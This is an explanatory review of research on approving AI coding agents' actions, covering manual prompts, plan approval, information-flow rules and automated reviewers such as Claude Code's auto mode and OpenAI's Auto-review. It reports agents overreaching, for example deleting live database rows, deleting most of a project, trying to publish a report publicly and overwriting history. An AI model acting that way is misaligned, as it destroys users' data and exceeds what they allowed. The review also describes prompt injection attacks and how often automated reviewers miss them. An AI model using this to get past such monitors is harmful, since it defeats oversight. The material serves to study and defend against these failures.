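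Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade sessions that its safety system had already flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. The comparison is weak because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The 6.3% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary sessions, since all of these had been flagged. Still, it suggests that manual approval also lets serious harm through in real use.

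Many developers admit to approving agents' actions without checking them carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without looking closely. For at least one kind, 64% said "often" or "very often". The share for individual kinds ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of respondents said they skimmed permission requests, and about a fifth said they approved them by default.

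Wu and colleagues also found little sign that developers who were careful about the agent's code were more careful about its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that developers are responsible for the code afterwards, whereas a command the agent runs may leave no trace in the code.

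Knowing about the risks did not make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a poor sign for any training that mainly tells people about the dangers, though it does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

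### Eighteen actions, seven of them unrequested

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without a software background, who are more like the clerk. In an online simulation, 113 participants supervised an assistant that sorted out an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions, without technical commands.

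Yan compared three ways of dividing up the decisions:

- **Deciding everything.** The participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **A model as a filter.** A model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. These included all seven overreach actions, so the participant still had the last word on each of them.
- **Rules written in advance.** The participant first chose a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The choices were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". Five necessary actions fitted no category and ran automatically.

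| | Decided everything | Model as a filter | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who decided on every action blocked the most overreach and still allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were distinguishing between the two. They took only about eight seconds per action.

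The people who wrote rules did worst. After adjusting for differences between the actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with the filter, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

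The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for ten. The 35 rule-writers faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their automatic rules let 15 through, and they were asked about the other 199. They approved 133 of those, or 67%, whereas people who decided everything approved 40%.

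Part of this difference arises because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those who did see them were more permissive on average. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all 245 actions went ahead, however the rules dealt with them. Yan's data do not show why. One guess is that people who have just written rules feel already protected, much as some employees felt safer after seeing a phishing lesson. Participants in all three groups, including the rule-writers, felt well in control.

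"Ask" was still an understandable choice, because participants did not know what the assistant would try to do. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" there. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

People's earlier answers did not reliably predict what they approved. Before the simulation, participants had said how the assistant should handle examples of this kind, such as reading their private messages to fill in some details. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later received a prompt about a matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or just been less strict when the assistant asked.

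Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not require it, even if the participant was glad of it. Among people who decided everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The 59.6% is therefore the share of unrequested actions that people turned down, which is not quite the share of harmful actions they caught.

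Yan first assigned participants at random, but then put all later recruits in the group that wrote rules, to bring its size closer to the others. If the later recruits had been unusually permissive, they could have produced the result. Yan checked this by analysing only the 94 people from the first stage, 16 of whom had written rules. The gap between the rule writers and the people who decided everything was even larger, at 25.0 points, though less certain because the group was small.

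### When agents damaged people's files

The participants in these experiments had nothing of their own to lose. For cases in which people did, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

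Zhong and colleagues concluded that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the agent could act without asking, for example because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, including a few of the same reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed choice. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves anything the script contains.

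In a case similar to the clerk's, a user of Cursor, a programming tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

So when user review failed, it was usually because nobody had reviewed the action. Anthropic's experiment could not measure this, because every tester saw a prompt. However, we can't work out from the reports how often review fails, because people write a report when an agent wipes a disk but hardly ever when they have refused a command that would have done so. Classifying the causes also took judgement. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, then had an agent classify all 290 and checked its work.

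The reports suggest that people are much better at noticing damage than at foreseeing it. In 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user became aware of the harm, the user noticed it immediately. But some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where they knew whether the user could recover it.

### Why people did better in Yan's study

A further experiment helps compare Yan's result with Anthropic's. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, presented in four kinds of prompt. Twenty of them saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. The table compares these twenty with Anthropic's testers and with the people in Yan's study who decided everything.

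| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Coding | Judging requests | Judging requests |
| Harmful or unrequested actions | 1 per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A short description | A plain-language description |
| Share of those actions refused | 13.6% | 45.0% | 59.6% |
| Share of other actions refused | Not reported | 8.3% | 5.9% |

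None of these researchers varied the conditions one at a time, so any explanation of the gap is partly conjecture. Low stakes can't explain it, because no participant's own property was at risk in any of the three experiments.

The most likely cause is that bad requests were so common in the two smaller studies. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were overreach, so participants who had refused two or three had good reason to be suspicious of the next action. A tester who had approved 50 harmless commands had learned to expect the next one to be harmless too.

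*Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence that people's suspicion of an agent may wear off after a single success. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. They fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, and were usually confident about the ones they missed. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when the agent had written one correct piece of code between that failure and the hidden fault. The numbers are small, and checking code is different from answering a prompt.

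It probably also mattered that Yan's participants had nothing else to do. They were told, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts". For Anthropic's testers, the prompts interrupted their main task, which was coding. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised recordings of a web-browsing agent on sites designed to manipulate visitors. They almost always checked the agent's action when it asked them to, for example before placing an order. Otherwise they tended to accept what it did unless something looked odd. Each person supervised only eight tasks, so the requests were still rare enough to stand out.

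The questions in Yan's study were also easier to answer. "Read your private messages" is easy to understand, and participants knew what they had asked the assistant to do, whereas Anthropic's testers had to work out what a command would do. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, two-thirds of the harmful requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor after filling it with data that the user said not to share. The conventional prompt mentioned neither the user's restriction nor the earlier steps. Even so, volunteers who saw that prompt refused 45% of the harmful requests and only 8.3% of the others. This suggests that people who expect trouble and have time to look for it can do fairly well even with a poor prompt.

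The clerk's position is somewhere between those of the testers and Yan's participants. She knows what she asked for, which should help her recognise overreach if the prompt describes it plainly. But she has invoices to pay, and most of what her agent proposes is harmless, so she would probably catch fewer than the six in ten that Yan found, and fewer still after some weeks. In the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, dangerous requests were far more common than in her work, and students still became much worse at rejecting them within three weeks.

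## Whether better questions restore the user's judgement

Supporters of user-centred design can reply that the worst of these results came from bad questions. Anthropic's testers had to judge raw commands, one after another, in the middle of other work. People might decide better if the agent asked about something they understand, while they can still change course, and told them what would happen. Designers could also make the agent ask less often, or have it work out what users want from things they do anyway.

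### Approving a plan

Many programming agents can write a plan before they change anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose plan covers the goal, the files to change, the steps and the risks. The user either approves the plan or sends it back for revision. A plan for the clerk's duplicates might read "find every file with 'copy' in its name and delete them all permanently". She can object to that plan even if she doesn't know what an asterisk does in a command.

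Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, and takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans. But users may also have more to object to in a plan, because it contains many decisions. If each decision has a 3% chance of being unwanted, a plan with 16 of them has about a 39% chance of containing at least one unwanted decision (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users would then reject plans and single requests at about the reported rates even if they looked equally hard at both.

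Plans also reveal vague requests. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks for a plan because the request is "relatively vague" and the agent might otherwise do a lot of expensive work in the wrong direction. A rejection may also reflect only a minor objection. Someone who dislikes a single step has to send the whole plan back, and Anthropic's figure does not separate these requests for changes from outright refusals.

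Still, a plan can reveal the problems that developers say make them step in, before any damage is done. Wu and colleagues found that developers intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), the developers who concentrated their supervision on planning used agents to look for gaps in a plan, and sometimes had several agents criticise it.

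To test whether people judge plans well, researchers have to show them both good and bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, with an agent that wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were perfect and three were faulty. Among people who could not edit the plans, trust was appropriate in 81% to 97% of cases when the plan was perfect, but in only 3% to 21% when it was faulty. They trusted nearly every plan because the faulty ones also looked plausible.

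About half of the participants could edit the plans, and most did. Their changes improved one faulty plan, which had combined two actions in a single step, causing the agent to miss one of the transactions. Nobody got the right result with the original plan, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. On average, though, editing made another faulty plan and all three perfect plans worse. People who could edit also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

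Approving a good plan doesn't ensure that the agent carries it out well. In one task the plan was perfect, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of the people who could step in while the agent worked, 22% to 23% got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not.

Software can hold the agent to part of what the user approved. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that uses a request or plan to work out which permissions the agent needs, then lets the user check and change them before they take effect. If the clerk's plan were only to list duplicates, the agent would not get permission to delete them. The system can't help if she approves a plan that includes the wrong deletion. She also has to keep track of overlapping permissions, because when she removes one, another may still give the agent the same access.

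### Choosing when to interrupt

Once they have a plan, many agents work to the end without asking the user whether the work is still going as intended. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use such agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the job without the agent.

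Zhou and colleagues treat the question of when to check an agent's work as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time, but a late check lets the agent build on its mistakes. Suppose the clerk waits while an agent carries out ten steps of 20 seconds each. Each step has a 90% chance of being right, and a wrong one spoils everything after it. The chance of a mistake in the first five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If there is a mistake, a check after step five saves the 100 seconds the agent would have spent on the last five. The average saving is therefore 41 seconds, and the check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If each step is 99% reliable, the average saving falls to about five seconds.

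The full model also includes the time it takes to find a mistake, and works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule. Zhou and colleagues tested it with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The scheduled checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

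The experiment measured time, not safety, and the model assumes that the agent can always redo a step. If the agent emails a contract to a stranger in step three, a check after step five comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

Their results also depend on what people do while the agent works, which took up 78% of the total time. A clerk who pays invoices in the meantime loses less than one who just waits when the agent has to redo something, but more when it interrupts her. The participants also had good reason to look carefully, since six of their seven trials contained a mistake.

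### Describing what will change

A check just before an irreversible action comes at the right time, but the user still has to understand the action. The table shows the clerk's command beside a description of it that software could give her.

| The command | What it will change |
|---|---|
| `find invoices -name "*copy*" -delete` | Permanently deletes 14 files from "invoices" and its subfolders. Thirteen are identical to another file in the folder. "signed photocopy of contract.pdf" is not. The files will not go to the recycle bin. The last backup was on Friday. |

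The software can produce this account by running the same search without `-delete`, comparing the files it finds with the rest of the folder, and looking up the date of the backup. The clerk then sees the effect before she acts, as Yee recommended, and sees the name of the one file she would want to keep. The software should not rely on the agent's own description, because a prompt injection might cause the agent to describe the deletion as harmless. It should also check again after she approves, in case the files have changed.

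Not every command can be previewed this way. A script's next step may depend on something it downloads. In those cases, making the action reversible may be more useful, since people usually notice damage more readily than they foresee it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for limits on what the agent could do, a view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions.

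An action can also be harmless on its own but complete a harmful sequence. In the auditor scenario from Hossain and colleagues, the user wants to send only totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to put individual invoice rows in the report. A prompt that describes only the last step, sending a file to an approved recipient, gives the user no reason to refuse.

Their remedy is a prompt based on a record of what the agent has done, including which files it used to make which others. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction and names the file and recipient. It also states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, so sending it would pass them to the auditor. The user still has to judge whether this breaks her restriction, because the prompt doesn't call it a violation. She can check each statement by opening the events behind it.

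The table compares this prompt, in the last row, with the three others in the experiment.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
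| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised version, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved the same share of harmful requests, 7 of 30, with either prompt.

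The statements in the experiment were also correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that must find such consequences by itself, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, reported insufficient evidence for six and missed seven. A user who has learned to rely on its statements may be less suspicious of an action it has missed.

The better, more detailed prompt also takes twice as long to answer as the short description. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and people keep deciding as well as they did in the experiment. Answering 1,000 detailed prompts takes an extra 4.7 hours and catches 0.31 more dangerous requests on average, which is about 15 hours for each additional one caught. At $30 an hour this costs about $460, and people would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests along the way. That may be reasonable for payments and confidential files, but not for every command.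 In practice people would probably also become less attentive with repetition, so a detailed prompt works best if they rarely see one.

### Following where data came from

Rules that users wrote in advance gave the least protection in Yan's experiment, but a designer can write rules that don't require users to foresee what the agent will do. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions need approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it. The clerk's request is labelled as trusted and an email from outside as untrusted.

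Anything the agent produces inherits the stricter labels of the material it used. A summary of a trusted file and an untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

The software then applies two rules. An action with consequences can go ahead without a prompt if the agent chose it using only trusted data. The agent may also send data without a prompt if everyone who receives it is allowed to read it. Otherwise, the software prompts the user. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't trigger a payment without a prompt, because the software checks the labels, not the wording.

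Under these rules, an agent that reads a single outside email would need approval for every later action with consequences. To avoid this, the software can hide the email behind a placeholder, which the agent can pass on without reading the text. If the agent has to read the email, it can ask the user to vouch for the whole message. For a harmless email that lists ten tasks, the user then answers one question instead of approving ten actions.

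Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that is given the rules and plans its work to need fewer approvals. They tested it on office, banking and travel tasks, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. An agent that asked before every action with consequences needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed. Adding the basic rules reduced this to 32.4. The agent without rules needed up to 2.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia, which completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3%.

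No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would answer the remaining prompts correctly, but other studies give good reason to doubt this. Fewer prompts should help somewhat. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rules remove only harmless ones, cutting the number of prompts by a factor of 2.9 leaves one dangerous request in about 345. At ten seconds per prompt, the clerk would find it after just under an hour of reading instead of 2.8 hours. But when one answer vouches for a whole email, a mistake can do more harm. If an attacker has added an eleventh task to the list, one careless click approves that too. Michael and Roesner also think Prudentia demands a lot of effort from users, because the system still depends on their answers.

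The rules are meant to stop attacks and can't catch an agent's own mistakes. The clerk herself asked for the duplicates to be deleted, so if the agent has read nothing untrusted, it may run the `find` command without asking for approval and delete the contract. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their rules can replace approval only as a defence against attacks.

### Taking permission from what the user does

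People already grant some permissions without answering a prompt. When the clerk uploads an invoice to a website, her browser opens a file picker and she chooses the file. Her choice gives the website access to that file and no others, so the browser doesn't need to ask whether the site may read it.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended this idea to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. The operating system provides buttons that an app can place on its own screen. When the user presses the camera button, the system takes one photo and gives it to the app, which gets no further access to the camera.

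The app must not be able to fake the user's consent. The system accepts input only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, so the app can't press the button itself. It also can't cover part of the button to change its meaning. The button starts working only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops an app from moving it under the user's finger at the last moment.

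Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps to see how often this would work. Of the 143 uses of such resources, 62% followed directly from something the user did and needed access only once or for one session. They concluded that only five of the apps needed permanent access, although Android at the time gave it to every app that asked at installation. The design also fits what people expect. In a survey of 186 people, most thought an app could not use the camera until they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it should not be able to.

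An app can still trick people into pressing a real button, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses, and a user who falls for this gives away her location without seeing a prompt. But apps can use prompts to trick people too. Where the method fits, it removes the decision that people tend to make badly. Egelman, Finifter and colleagues (2012), in *How To Ask For Permission*, likewise proposed choosing a suitable way to grant each permission, and their preliminary evaluation suggested that this would reduce the number of warnings.

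### When the agent chooses the steps

User-driven access control works best when the user's action and the app's access happen together, as when she takes a photo. It is harder to apply to an app that backs up her files every 12 hours. Roesner and colleagues proposed letting the user set up such a schedule once. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* similarly concluded that separate prompts may be unnecessary for resources that apps use mostly in response to the user, but that background access needs its own authorisation.

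Most of what an agent does resembles access in the background. The clerk types one sentence, and the agent then decides which folders to open, which files to compare and what to delete, with no further action from her. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why the older alternatives also fit badly. An agent can't request all its permissions at installation, because nobody knows yet what its tasks will require, and asking each time would interrupt the user constantly. The 205 participants in their study also often granted too much or too little access.

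Some agents make the problem worse by operating the screen themselves. If the system accepts an agent's click on the camera button, the click no longer shows what the user wants. Readers of Microsoft's Windows 7 post had the same worry about programs that imitate clicks. If the system accepts only physical clicks, as Roesner and colleagues intended, the agent has to stop at every such button and wait for the user, who is again approving steps one at a time.

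The user can still choose at the start what the agent may work on. If the clerk drags the invoices folder onto the agent, the agent can access everything in that folder, including the contract, but none of her other folders. She could instead select only the duplicates, but finding them is most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

A designer could instead let the agent look for likely duplicates with permission only to read, and have the operating system show them in a picker. The clerk would select the files she wants to delete, and the agent would get permission to delete only those. As with number matching, she could not answer just by pressing "approve". None of these studies tested such a picker, and if it had a "select all" button, she might soon press it without reading the list. The designer could leave that button out when the list is short, and put any file without an identical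 original at the top.

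## Whether a machine should approve instead

Even a well-designed picker works only if the clerk reads the list, and she may not on a busy morning. An automated reviewer does not tire, and the one in Anthropic's experiment did no worse late in a session. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and many of an agent's actions are harder to judge.

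### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic released a preview of its reviewer, called "auto mode", in March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the feature as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off every check to let the agent work without interruption. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

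Each tool call goes through roughly these steps:

1. The software applies the user's standing rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that rules to refuse or to ask take effect before the reviewer is involved. Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python".
2. Calls that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review.
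3. Other calls, including shell commands, go to the reviewer. It first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, it reasons about it more carefully before deciding.
4. An allowed call runs. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer route or ask the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

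In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach it. (A separate check scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.)

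The disadvantage is that the reviewer may lack an important fact. Suppose the clerk's agent lists the invoices folder before issuing the command to delete every file with "copy" in its name. The list includes "signed photocopy of contract.pdf", but the reviewer never receives the list. It receives only her request to clear out the duplicates and a command that seems to do so. It might still block the command because the deletion is permanent, without knowing that the contract is among the files. The default rules reprinted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) do not give the agent general permission to destroy existing files.

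### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, released in April, has a narrower job. It replaces the user only when Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits. Actions that Codex could already take without asking the user are still not reviewed.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's does. It gets the conversation and the results of relevant tool calls. It can also look things up without changing anything, although OpenAI says it rarely does, so it could find out which files the clerk's command would delete. But text that an attacker has hidden in the tool results can reach it too.

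If the reviewer denies a request, Codex must find a substantially safer way to continue or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, stop Codex's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. In artificial tests, it denied 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send out data and secrets. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the tests also included attacks that deleted or altered data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses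 minor. These results are similar to the 89% for Anthropic's reviewer, but each company used its own test cases, so the results don't show which reviewer is better.

### What happened in real sessions

The main evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity Anthropic examined.

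But users chose the mode themselves, and some keep manual approval for risky work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but verifies each call himself when the agent can change the company's live systems. If many users do the same, manual approval will look worse than auto mode even if it works equally well.

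Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whether a person or a machine approves the actions. The rate would then be 6.3% for manual approval if 59% of its flagged sessions involved live systems, and 2.4% for auto mode if 16% did. That would be a big difference in how people use the two modes, but we can't rule it out because Anthropic did not report what kind of work the sessions involved.

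The percentages could also mislead because they leave out the sessions that the system did not flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 with auto mode. About six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have done slightly worse overall, despite its lower percentage.

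### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's reviewer with artificial attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic never received some of the attacks. Among these, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended beyond attacks Anthropic already knew about. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in normal work.

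Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 scenarios ten times, and the table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| | All checks off | With the automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% is a good result for Claude Code, but it is weak evidence about the reviewer, because the attacks hardly ever worked on Claude even without one. In Codex, switching from full access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds, but the switch restores the sandbox as well as adding a reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

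A product can resist every attack in a fixed set and still be vulnerable to a new one. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the test, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode 80% of the time.

### Danger is easier to judge than permission

Wang and colleagues argued that only people can say what they want, so a reviewer can't identify wishes they leave unstated. Anthropic's test of its own reviewer gives this objection some support. The reviewer missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy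 up some work as permission to overwrite the record of earlier versions.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where such mistakes were especially likely. They wrote 128 requests about routine system maintenance, many of them vague, and put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the request. Many of these were edits to project files, which the reviewer does not check. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the request and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

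Ji and colleagues point out that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their cases difficult. They also ran their test in the spring, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Still, a reviewer that catches most commands that are clearly dangerous can do badly when it has to work out which of several similar items the user meant.

Anthropic responds by making the reviewer interpret requests narrowly. It instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them. If the agent then asks which branches the user means, the user can supply the missing information. This works only when the reviewer notices that information is missing, which it often failed to do in the test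 by Ji and colleagues.

### Running the command before judging it

Some of the information a reviewer lacks is about the computer, not the user. The same command can clear temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a script it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that lets the reviewer judge a command by its effects instead of its wording.

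Caper saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there without internet access. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

On 682 programming tasks, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of cases with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Both the agent and the reviewer ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so these figures do not describe the product Anthropic sells. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, the rate was 10.0%.

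In a further test, the researchers hid harmful behaviour in programs that a user had asked the agent to run, and paired each with a harmless program that needed the same command. Without a record of each command's effects, their reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With the record, it blocked 1.0% of them and 84.3% of the harmful ones. Making the reviewer stricter would not have achieved this, because the commands in each pair were worded identically.

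Caper could report that the clerk's command had deleted 14 files, including a signed photocopy. A model might well flag that as suspicious, but it still couldn't check whether the original was in the filing cabinet. Because the decision to allow an action comes after the action itself, the method also suits only actions that software can reverse, which excludes sending an email or paying an invoice.

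### Predicting what the user would say

A reviewer could also try to predict the user's own decision, which would account for differences between people. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this in their study of 205 people, which covered only data sharing. Participants said whether a fictional assistant could give particular details to particular services, such as a passport to a travel service. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no for now and be asked again later. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their other answers, helped by a program that looked for people with similar preferences.

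The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. The system would have wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests the user had refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those she had allowed. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system decided only if its confidence was very high, but that covered just 25.9% of the requests. Accuracy was much lower for some sensitive details, such as payment methods (59.1%).

The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks because 69% of the decisions in the data were permissions. A program that allowed everything would have been right that often without protecting anyone. The model was right 66.9% of the time for a user whose earlier decisions were unknown, and 77.7% of the time when it had examples from one to four of the user's earlier tasks.

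Wu, Yang and colleagues also tested the model only on requests that participants had answered with "always" or "never". On average, those were fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, so the accuracy figure leaves out the decisions that people wanted to keep for themselves.

People's answers can be wrong too. When the assistant asked for details it did not need, participants who believed it needed them agreed to share them about 78% of the time. Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest letting software decide when it is confident and asking the user otherwise. That could spare her some routine questions, but software that predicts her answers would also copy her mistakes, so the system would still need a separate check for danger.

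### A better judge can still let something through

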